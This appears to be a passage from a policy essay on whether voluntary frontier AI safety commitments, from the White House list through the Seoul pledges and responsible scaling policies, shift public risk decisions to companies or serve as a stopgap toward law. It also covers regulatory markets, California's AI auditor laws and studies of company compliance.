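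One reply to the objection is that declining to decide is itself a political act. Lukes described keeping a question off the agenda as one kind of power, and a government that knows about a danger and could act on it is partly responsible for who decides instead. Khlaaf and West make a related point, writing that global governance efforts have allowed "implicit acceptance" of thresholds set by people with a stake in the technology.

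There is good evidence that governments knew setting risk thresholds was their responsibility. On May 22, 2024, the day after the companies signed at Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), these included thresholds for help with building biological and chemical weapons. The United States later gave up some of the authority it had claimed. Rost notes that an executive order of January 2025 revoked earlier orders that had established federal AI safety requirements. But the main requirement for frontier developers had been to report their safety tests, so the revocation did not remove any federal power to block a release.

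This reply shows that governments made a choice, but not that a decision moved to companies. Governments decline to decide many things, and if every case counted as depoliticization, the concept would cover most of private life. The reply also assumes that governments were able to decide. In the UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said that the public and government leaders lacked the visibility to assess the risks of frontier models. Governments could have demanded the information by law, but setting a sensible biological threshold would still have taken time.

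A better reply is that governments convened the pledges. Britain and South Korea announced that they had "secured" the Seoul commitments. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* uses the same verb for the White House list, although the fact sheet it quotes describes promises that the companies "have chosen to undertake". Britain had also described what a good company policy should contain. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* sets out nine practices, the first of which has developers specify risk thresholds in advance. Governments therefore took up the question of intolerable risk, helped to settle the form of the answer, and announced a text in which each company supplies the content. This looks like the metagovernance that Fawcett and Marsh described.

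Even so, convening the summit did not in itself transfer decisions to companies. Neither government had been approving models before the summit, and a company that refused to sign would have been just as free to release them. For companies such as Meta and Amazon, which published their first policies around the time of the French summit, the pledge probably made their decisions about how much risk to accept more visible. They had been making those decisions before that, without publishing a policy of this kind that outsiders could criticize.

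The objection therefore succeeds on a strict reading of the relocation test, because no public body had been making the biological decision before the companies did. Governments' role as conveners supports a more modest charge, that they recognized a public question and then endorsed private authority over it. This criticism is still serious because official endorsement can make a company's threshold look like an agreed standard when no public body has agreed to it.

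The case would be stronger if a government had been about to act and held back because of the commitments. The most obvious candidate is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to intense pressure from an industry that fought the bill and from members of Congress who feared for California's innovation economy. It does not mention the voluntary commitments as a reason.

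## The case that the commitments were a stopgap on the way to law

Many designers of the commitments agree with the critics that companies should not have the final say over how much catastrophic risk the public bears. They expected companies to decide this for a while, because companies could act in months and legislatures would need years. Meanwhile, developers would learn which tests and safeguards work, and lawmakers could make those compulsory. If the designers were right, the power that companies hold under the Seoul text is a step toward public rules.

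### What the designers said at the time

On the day the Biden administration announced the first commitments, Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, called them "a promising step" and said that managing the risk of AI would require new laws and regulations. He gave social media as an example of the harm that powerful technology can do without safeguards. In the accompanying text, the White House promised executive action and work on bipartisan legislation, and described the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime".

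Anna Makanju of OpenAI, one of the signatories, similarly said that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to policymakers' ongoing discussion of new laws. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described American legislators as still gathering information and not close to enacting a national AI law.

The idea behind frontier safety policies came mostly from outside government. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been advising several organizations on what it called responsible scaling policies, and it published an introduction to them a week after Anthropic released the first one. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), as edited that October, states that voluntary commitments will not be enough and that "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". METR wanted rules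 requiring developers to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and to restrict them when nothing else would contain the danger. It thought these rules should eventually include industry standards, outside audits, national regulation and international enforcement.

Voluntary policies would be a testbed for such rules because companies could adopt the policies quickly and revise them as they learned. METR hoped that several developers would write policies within a few months, that outsiders would compare and criticize the policies, and that the developers would work out the practical details by following them. Governments could then start from tested practices and hire people who had experience with them. METR added that outsiders would probably want higher standards than the companies had chosen.

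Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, set it out more fully in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He wrote that if-then commitments could help by "prototyping, battle-testing, and building consensus around a potential framework for regulation". He argued that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, because they would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Dangerous capabilities would also get cheaper to build, which would bring in developers who had made no commitments. He concluded that regulators should ultimately be stricter with AI developers than the developers would be with themselves.

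Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on its 2026 policy. These ties are a reason to check his later account of the goals against what he and others wrote in 2023.

### How a pledge could lead to a law

A pledge can show that a practice is feasible. Legislators considering a law that would require filters on questions about biological weapons need to know whether the filters work, what they cost and how often they block a student's innocent question. Anthropic has run such filters since May 2025 and describes their cost to the company as reasonable, which makes it harder for opponents of the law to claim that filters are impractical.

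Wildeford considers this kind of evidence crucial because well-meant rules can backfire if nobody has tried them first. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, under which full environmental reviews sometimes take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects. But companies mostly try measures within their means, which limits the evidence they can provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. No company will demonstrate that level of security by itself, even if a legislature wants to require it.

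Pledges also give lawmakers text to copy or argue with. METR's list of what a good policy needs could serve as the outline of a statute: limits on dangerous capabilities, the protections required at each limit, a testing procedure, a response when protections fall short, and a way for others to verify all this. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper describes one possible limit in more detail. Its example is a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist expertise. A model would cross the limit if its advice gave this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A legislator who thinks 10% is far too high can propose 1%, which is easier than drafting a limit from scratch.

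METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the thinking behind these policies. His *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) argues that they show existing practice, which can inform or justify regulation, and that they build the procedures and experience regulators would need. The danger is that lawmakers will keep the company's figure along with its wording. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2023 that governments might "simply enshrine RSPs into regulation" when they should do something more ambitious.

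Third, pledges can lower industry resistance. A company that already tests its models has less reason to fight a law that requires testing, though it may still fight a stricter law. The if-then form may also widen support. People who think dangerous models are decades away can accept a rule that imposes little burden until tests find a danger, while people who think such models are close expect the same rule to apply soon. Karnofsky thought this broader agreement would make well-designed regulation easier to get.

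Finally, a company that keeps its promises has a reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules. Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners. Suppose safeguards cost a company $10 million a year, and a rival without them releases its models sooner and takes $15 million a year of the careful company's business. A law requiring both to adopt safeguards would then be worth $15 million a year to the careful company, because it would still pay for its safeguards but stop losing that business.

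But the careful company could save the whole $25 million by abandoning its safeguards, without having to persuade a legislature. It therefore has reason to seek a law only if something deters it from breaking its promise, such as concern for its reputation or the convictions of its staff. METR suggested an escape clause that might have helped. The clause would have let a company continue without adequate safeguards because of the risks from less careful rivals, but only after it had exhausted its other options, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would also have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

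Wildeford describes another route to law, through the courts, that needs no new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers filter questions about weapons, a developer without filters could find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. This gives companies an incentive to be careful in advance. But a negligence case normally begins after someone has suffered harm, which is a serious weakness when the harm could be an epidemic.

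### The comparison with aviation

Wildeford's main historical precedent is aviation. He says airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices and technical standards through industry associations, and these later became the foundation for federal regulations. He sees AI following the same path. Companies write their own policies, governments and companies agree on broader commitments such as the Seoul text, and the practices that work become industry norms. If some companies ignore these practices, or the practices prove insufficient, governments make them binding and can add requirements.

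This makes early aviation sound more voluntary than it was. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when American passenger airlines were still tiny, and the Act gave federal officials the power to license pilots and certify aircraft. Industry standards did contribute to later rules, but for most of that time they developed alongside a regulator. Aviation may instead show that law and voluntary practice can develop together, which is a weaker argument for waiting to legislate.

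Wildeford himself doubts that AI can follow the same path at the same speed. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and other industries could learn from their accidents. He cites the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. An AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from. The dam also doesn't support the stopgap view well, because a disaster prompted the law. If AI laws also tend to need a disaster, good voluntary practice could improve the text of a law without getting it passed any sooner.

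### What Anthropic and Karnofsky concluded in 2026

When Anthropic released its rewritten policy in February 2026, it reviewed its hopes for the original. It had hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It had also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic planned to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time models needed the most demanding safeguards, it hoped to be working with governments on measures that no company could manage alone.

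Anthropic reports success with the first two hopes. The policy pushed it to develop better filters, and the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic also points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It says the principles behind the voluntary policies "helped to inform" early AI policy. This claim is modest, and a resemblance between a company policy and a statute would not prove a stronger one.

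The plan to build agreement around thresholds mostly failed. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Without a clear result, the company had a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

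Anthropic also admitted that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly" and that safety discussions had not yet gained meaningful traction at the federal level. Policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. The admission is more believable because companies rarely volunteer that their strategy has fallen short. But it was also convenient, since Anthropic cited the political climate as one reason for replacing commitments it might have found very hard to keep.

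Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, described three original goals that month:

1. to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because falling short of a public standard would embarrass them;
2. to create a testbed for practices that could feed into regulation;
3. to build agreement about the risks and about what would reduce them.

The testbed goal matters most for the stopgap view, and Karnofsky had two scenarios in mind. If political will to reduce AI risk turned out to be strong, governments would treat the companies' practices as a minimum and add stricter legal requirements. If it was weak, the voluntary policies might be the best protection available.

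By 2026 he thought the outcome was mixed. A substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed was a requirement to have something like a responsible scaling policy. But he saw nothing close to a law requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. He wrote that in the current political environment, it is much easier for regulators to require what developers already do.

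This changed what he hoped for. He once put more weight on companies agreeing that an ambitious safety regime would be desirable, which might make one more likely. He now puts more weight on companies adopting measures that do not slow them down, which regulation can then gradually require. That may be realistic, but it concedes a lot to the critics. If the law mainly requires what companies have already found convenient, companies have still made the important choices, and the statute only makes those choices binding.

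### Whether a stopgap needs an end date

A stopgap is temporary, and the White House commitments are meant to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. But if Congress never acts, they can continue for as long as the companies choose to keep them. A fixed expiry date would have put more pressure on the government. If the commitments had lapsed at the end of 2025, for example, officials would have had to choose openly between passing a law, negotiating new promises and having neither.

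There are good reasons to avoid a fixed date. In 2023 nobody knew how quickly the science of testing would develop, and a deadline could have produced a hasty law or a period with no safeguards. Companies also cannot commit a legislature to act. In his Carnegie paper, Karnofsky gave only a rough timetable, in which formal standards and audits would get more emphasis after one or two years and regulation would perhaps be possible after about two. Those two years have passed, but he attached no consequences to missing the timetable.

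A trigger could serve the same purpose as a date, and Anthropic's thresholds were meant to be triggers. In practice, it was too hard to judge whether a model had crossed them, as the tests of biological knowledge showed. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince governments.

METR's escape clause could have been another trigger, since a company that invoked it would have to announce that its work was unsafe. Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic had to invoke such a clause before changing the policy, but decided against it, partly because he expected that nobody would be alarmed and that other developers would learn they could drop their promises once keeping them became inconvenient. He may be right about the politics, but his reasoning means the people responsible for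 the trigger had stopped believing it would work.

A stopgap doesn't need a fixed end date, but it needs some event that obliges somebody to act, preferably one that the companies do not judge for themselves. For example, governments could have announced in Seoul that they would introduce a bill if any signatory failed to publish a policy by the French summit. The commitments had no such trigger, so whether they were temporary depended almost entirely on the intentions of the people involved.

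It also makes the view hard to test. Karnofsky's two scenarios make the policies look worthwhile whether political support is strong or weak, but the policies themselves could reduce that support. In 2023 he considered the risk that governments might see the policies as sufficient and not regulate, and he judged it "relatively low and worth it". Christiano stated more clearly what would change his mind, writing that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the policies made regulation harder. He believed they made it easier, but noted that he was not an expert in this area and was relying partly on his impression of what people with more policy experience thought.

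### Whether law was the aim from the start

Biden called for new laws on the first day of the White House commitments, so the aim of legislation was clearly not added later in response to complaints that voluntary policies let companies off too lightly. The record is less clear on whether responsible scaling policies had this aim from the start.

On October 26, 2023, a month after the introduction first appeared, METR added the statement that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. According to a footnote, METR edited the paragraph because some readers worried that METR would seem to be endorsing the policies as a good substitute. *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, an online post, reproduces part of the original wording, which had a different emphasis. In it, METR called the policies "a pragmatic middle ground" and "one of the most promising paths forward", and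 said it wanted to help companies prevent dangerous situations in ways that "aren't unduly burdensome".

However, the original already contained the sentence about a testbed for future regulation. This was the last of METR's three reasons for supporting the policies, and METR presented it as a longer-term hope that also included standards and audits. METR therefore had this aim before the criticism began, but the critics seem to have made METR state it much more firmly.

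The early criticism also shows how readers understood the plan. One commenter on the original wording thought the policies might be sensible for a single company or country but were inadequate as a target for global coordination. This commenter also worried that talk of "strong, practical, field-tested" policies would create a false sense of security. Another saw a risk of safetywashing, in which companies appear safer than they are, but also thought written policies would give outsiders something concrete to criticize.

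A reader who replied to Christiano objected to the legislative plan. The reader argued that companies had invented a new risk management framework and ignored more established ones, so lobbying governments to enforce it would make things worse and amount to regulatory capture. This objection to using the policies as a basis for law would make little sense if the advocates had kept that aim to themselves.

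Karnofsky's 2026 account also matches what he wrote on October 27, 2023, before any of the laws that Anthropic now cites had passed. In *We're Not Ready* he predicted that, with enough political support, people would see industry policies as "a minimum for regulation". He was already answering critics by then, so the post is better evidence of what he thought in October than of what anyone intended in September. It also doesn't show why the companies signed. Whatever the designers hoped, Amazon or xAI may have wanted to prepare for a law, avoid one, or just please the governments that were asking.

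The role of pausing changed most in this account. In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. METR's escape clause supports him to some extent, because it allowed for companies that would not stop while others raced ahead. But *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its policy, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2023 that if political support for strict regulation was lacking, it would be "a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses". Political support did turn out to be weak, and Anthropic then withdrew its general promise to pause, so the voluntary standards lost much of what had made them valuable as a fallback.

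## The case for leaving safety rules to private bodies

Some people think private bodies should keep writing safety rules even when legislatures are ready to act, unlike those who defend the commitments as a stopgap until law replaces them. They accept that rule-making has shifted from the state to the market and argue that this can produce better rules. In the simplest version of this view, developers write their own rules. A more developed version has the government set the goals and license independent private bodies to regulate developers.

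### Expertise, speed and government failure

Developers know their own systems better than officials do. A company can examine a model throughout training and test it with its safeguards switched off, while officials mostly see what the company reports. Good rules also need a lot of technical detail. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023, revised 2026), Hadfield and Clark give the example of Canada's safety standard for soft toys. A toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimeters in seven seconds or less. They find nothing this exact in American or European rules for AI. They also doubt that governments could solve the problem by hiring engineers, because public employees would lack the incentives and support to invent new ways of overseeing AI.

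Private rules can also change faster than laws. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy in under three years. In California, a committee approved an early version of SB 813, a bill on AI auditors, in April 2025, but the governor did not sign it until September 2026 (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). But the freedom to revise rules quickly also let Anthropic withdraw its general promise to pause. A legislature can also speed up public rules by letting an agency update technical details without a new statute.

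Defenders of private rules add that governments fail too. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) takes this argument from the economist Harold Demsetz. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, had argued that free markets invest too little in research because it is risky, so the government or some other non-profit body should finance it. Demsetz replied that even if the market falls short of an ideal, that does not show that a government would come closer. He called Arrow's way of reasoning the nirvana approach.

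Zhang criticizes proposals to license or audit AI developers because their supporters describe the failings of companies but often do not ask whether officials, who may lack expertise and respond slowly, would do better. Zhang also thinks policymakers overlook the drawbacks of regulation and compare AI with an imaginary world that has no risk. For example, Zhang argues that a Chinese regulation on generative AI sets an unattainable standard, which will make chatbots refuse too many questions.

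The Chinese case supports Zhang less than it first appears to. Hadfield and Clark report that a standards body authorized by the Chinese government turned the regulation into numerical tests in 2024, the year after it took effect. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit addresses the problem that worries Zhang. Few democracies would want the political content of these rules, and nobody yet knows how they affect the quality and cost of AI systems. But they show that a state can produce detailed technical rules fairly quickly.

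Zhang's general point is still correct. Showing that a company chose its own threshold for biological weapons does not show that an agency would choose a better one. But the comparison also has to include the failings of markets. Zhang writes that companies under enough market pressure will keep reducing risks voluntarily, and that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. Users can often see that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, and many of the potential victims are not customers. Zhang also says that the essay does not challenge any specific proposal, so it gives little direct support for leaving catastrophic risks to companies.

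### How a regulatory market would work

Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the proposal would regulate. He and Hadfield first described the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and it works in five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident that roads are safe.
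2. Companies and non-profits apply for licenses as private regulators. To get one, they must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires developers to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Developers can choose between regulators and switch.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalizes violations. It may also build tools, such as software that searches driving data for signs of danger.
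5. The government audits the results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the license of a regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because they would all have to meet the government's standard. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit would draw investors and engineers into the work. Independent firms would then do some of the testing that AI companies now do themselves.

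A regulatory market could also help developers that operate in many countries. Hadfield and Clark point to an international effort to harmonize rules for medical devices, which began in 1992 and failed after twenty years. In their model, each government would set its own goals without having to agree on common rules, and a developer could hire a regulator licensed in several countries.

Hadfield and Clark do not think industry should choose the goals. They accept that private bodies have written good technical standards, such as the Franklin Institute's 1836 standards for steam boilers. But everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, whereas people disagree about how to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Hadfield and Clark say that leaving such choices to private actors creates a "democratic deficit". They therefore agree with much of the complaint that companies are making public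 decisions.

One proposal for licensing private safety testers uses biological weapons as its example. The government would set a date by which developers of frontier models must hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts, acting as the licensing agency, would judge whether each company's testing "warrants high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use a model to make non-state groups better at producing toxins for terrorism. The experts would define "high confidence" and could make the standard more precise as they gained experience.

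### California's audit laws

California came closest to trying this approach in early drafts of SB 813. Under a 2025 draft summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. To be designated, a body would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", and it could later have withdrawn a model's certificate. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise.

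Legislators removed most of this. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes a later version in which a state commission would have set minimum and advanced safety standards, but legislators removed the commission too. Governor Newsom signed the final bill on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors.

Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates expert auditors as independent verification organizations. The agency must consider whether the auditors can assess risks, employ qualified staff and stay independent of the companies they assess. Auditors may charge those companies market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

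AB 1405 applies to everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and only registered auditors may carry out these audits from that date. Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and give the audited company a signed report. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

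The table compares the two laws with Hadfield and Clark's model.

| Question | Regulatory market | California's laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety goal? | The government | The two laws set no new goal; audits check compliance with existing state law |
| Must developers buy oversight? | Yes | No |
| What can the private body do? | Write rules, monitor clients and penalize them | Audit a company and report its findings |
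| Can the state remove a private body? | Yes, by revoking its license | Yes, by ending its designation or registration |

California has therefore adopted the licensing part of a regulatory market but not the requirement to buy oversight. Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

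A California developer may still choose an audit because it could help in court. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq's legal summary, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, says the exact meaning is unclear but courts may count an audit in the company's favor. An audit that found serious problems could presumably help the plaintiff.

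The final version of SB 813 passed the state senate by 37 votes to 0. The Senate Rules Committee lists Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, as the source of the bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI gave up little by supporting the California bills, since neither requires it to hire an auditor.

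The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, saying California would be creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing. Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 because auditors had no objective standards to work from. These groups have an interest in lighter regulation, but the Chamber's objection is valid, because even an honest, independent auditor can lack an agreed way to tell whether a biological safeguard is good enough.

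### Objections to private regulators

A private regulator depends on fees from the companies it oversees, so it has a reason to please them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and cite two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were mostly not liable for their errors. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee the aircraft's safety properly.

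Supporters of private regulators reply that governments can revoke licenses and that rival regulators would have a reason to expose cheating. Governments would also have an easier job, because they might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

This last advantage almost disappears for frontier AI. METR's list of safety policies covers only twelve developers. If five regulators shared them equally, each would have two or three clients, and losing one could cost a regulator a third or half of its income from this work. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that competition is difficult to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI. The threat to revoke a regulator's license would also be weaker if the remaining regulators could not take on its clients.

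California's rule on payments only partly solves the problem. An auditor's fee cannot depend on this year's findings, but the company can hire a different auditor next year. An early version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit itself, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later might still be lenient.

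Governments also cannot easily measure results when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. With self-driving cars, a government can compare regulators by counting crashes. Suppose instead that one private regulator's clients create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack, and another's create a 2 in 10,000 chance. Over ten years, the chance of no attack would be about 99.9% for the first and 99.8% for the second. The government would almost certainly see the same record from both, even though one was twice as dangerous.

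In a regulatory market, the government would have to judge private regulators' testing methods, as the expert group does in Hadfield and Clark's example. That requires much of the expertise that governments are said to lack. Such a market may attract more investment in testing than a public agency would, but the government would still have to understand the tests.

The public could also find private rules hard to challenge. Hadfield and Clark criticize existing standards bodies for this, and report paying about $2,500 for 14 international AI standards that they could not share. A private regulator might likewise keep its methods secret to protect its business. In California, independent verification organizations must send the legislature yearly summaries of their methods, but they may redact trade secrets. People can report an auditor for misconduct, but that is different from objecting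 to how much risk the auditor accepts.

### Who would choose the acceptable risk

A full regulatory market would largely answer the complaint that public decisions have moved to companies. A legislature could set the biological threshold, and a resident who thought it too lax could vote or campaign for a stricter one. In Hadfield and Clark's example, however, the threshold is the phrase "high confidence", and unelected experts decide what it means. An unelected public body would make the decision, much as an independent central bank sets interest rates.

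Private regulators would permanently keep many of the detailed choices, and some of these would affect the threshold. For example, one regulator might have three specialists attack a model for a week, while another might use thirty for two months. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, so its developer would have a good reason to hire the first regulator. Unless the licensing agency noticed the difference, the market would lower the public standard without a vote.

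Hadfield and Clark could answer that officials already delegate many details, and that their model should be compared with the current system, in which companies choose both the goal and the test. This is a good answer if the state can take the decisions back. To do so, the state needs its own experts, enough money to audit the private regulators, and the political will to revoke a license. Hadfield and Clark say their model cannot fix a lack of political will. If the state lets its expertise decline because private regulators are doing the work, the decisions will be much harder to take back.

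California's laws do less to change who decides. An existing state law requires large frontier developers to write their own safety frameworks and comply with them. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without asking whether its threshold for biological risk was too lax. Such an audit would make it harder for companies to break their own rules, but it could also make their thresholds look more official, like the government announcements at Seoul.

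The arrangement may soon change. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered the state to publish the criteria for independent verification organizations by May 2027, earlier than SB 813 requires. He also asked for advice by November 16 on placing these organizations inside frontier companies and having them verify the companies' risk assessments. Verifying a risk assessment would not determine how much risk is acceptable. A 2026 draft of SB 813 called for considering whether the organizations could verify that a system's risk was "appropriate", which would have given private bodies a large part of that decision. Legislators deleted the provision but did not give the decision to a public body, so developers kept it.

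## Do companies keep their commitments?

A company can break a voluntary commitment, or change it before the time comes to keep it. If companies loosen their policies while legislatures are still debating, the stopgap view looks much weaker, because a stopgap has to hold until a law replaces it. The complaint that companies have taken over public decisions also gets stronger. When a legislature delegates a decision to an agency, the agency cannot rewrite the statute it works under, and courts can usually overturn a decision that goes beyond it. A developer that can revise its own limits at will has much more freedom, though the difference matters less in practice if it sticks to those limits even when doing so is expensive.

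### What companies disclosed about the White House list

The most detailed check of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they split the promise on societal risks into four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. With 16 companies, they had 480 company-indicator pairs to score.

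The researchers used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every pair, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. On average, companies had publicly documented only about half of what they promised. The published paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the company scores it lists average 52.5%.

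Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores it describes.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic described a program for detecting insider threats. Companies also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34%, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers on the White House list, or that they shared non-public information with the government.

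By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises them. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but those that made no audio or image models passed most of the watermarking indicators automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the business practices of the July signatories fit the commitments better. If so, their high scores may be due more to which companies signed first than to any effect of signing. The study doesn't compare the scores with company behavior before July 2023, so it cannot determine how much signing changed what the companies did.

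It also measures disclosure, which is different from compliance. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights very well but doesn't say how would score lower than one that publishes a description of mediocre security. A zero for weight security therefore does not mean that a company left its weights unprotected, and companies have good reasons to keep security details from potential thieves. Still, at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

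Earning a point is also weak evidence that a company kept its commitment. Because the commitments did not define success, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

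Companies sometimes judged themselves even more generously. Salesforce cited its bounty program as evidence that it encouraged outsiders to find flaws, but did not say that the program covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, although the commitments treat public reporting as a separate promise. The study's firmest finding is that, a year and a half after the first companies made their promises, the public had no reliable way to check most of them. That is a serious problem for a stopgap, because voters and legislators cannot tell whether it is working.

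### The Seoul deadline

One promise in the Seoul commitments should be much easier to check. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025, and at least eight had one by about that time.

Twenty companies have now signed the Seoul text, but METR's list of policies covers only twelve developers, so at least eight signatories are missing from it. This is a rough measure of compliance, because some companies signed just as the deadline arrived and a company could have published a document that METR doesn't count. Still, the short list is discouraging, because the promise was easy to keep when each company could choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

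Many of the policies that companies publish are too vague for anyone to check whether the companies follow them. Anthropic is easier to track than most because it keeps old versions of its policy online, logs its changes and has reported some of its own failures.

### How Anthropic treated its policy before 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced some of the tasks it used to measure autonomy without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required it to. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests had not been designed to show that models were a safe distance below the threshold, a margin the policy set at a sixfold increase in scale.

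Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, which is plausible. But in three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the policy. It extended the interval between tests, removed the ambiguity about updating tasks, and dropped the fixed margin, saying that its methods could not yet predict one with confidence. Removing a requirement that nobody knows how to meet may be sensible, but here the company that had missed the requirement also decided that it was unreasonable.

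In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of model weights. The standard had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined to include employees who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into use the same month.

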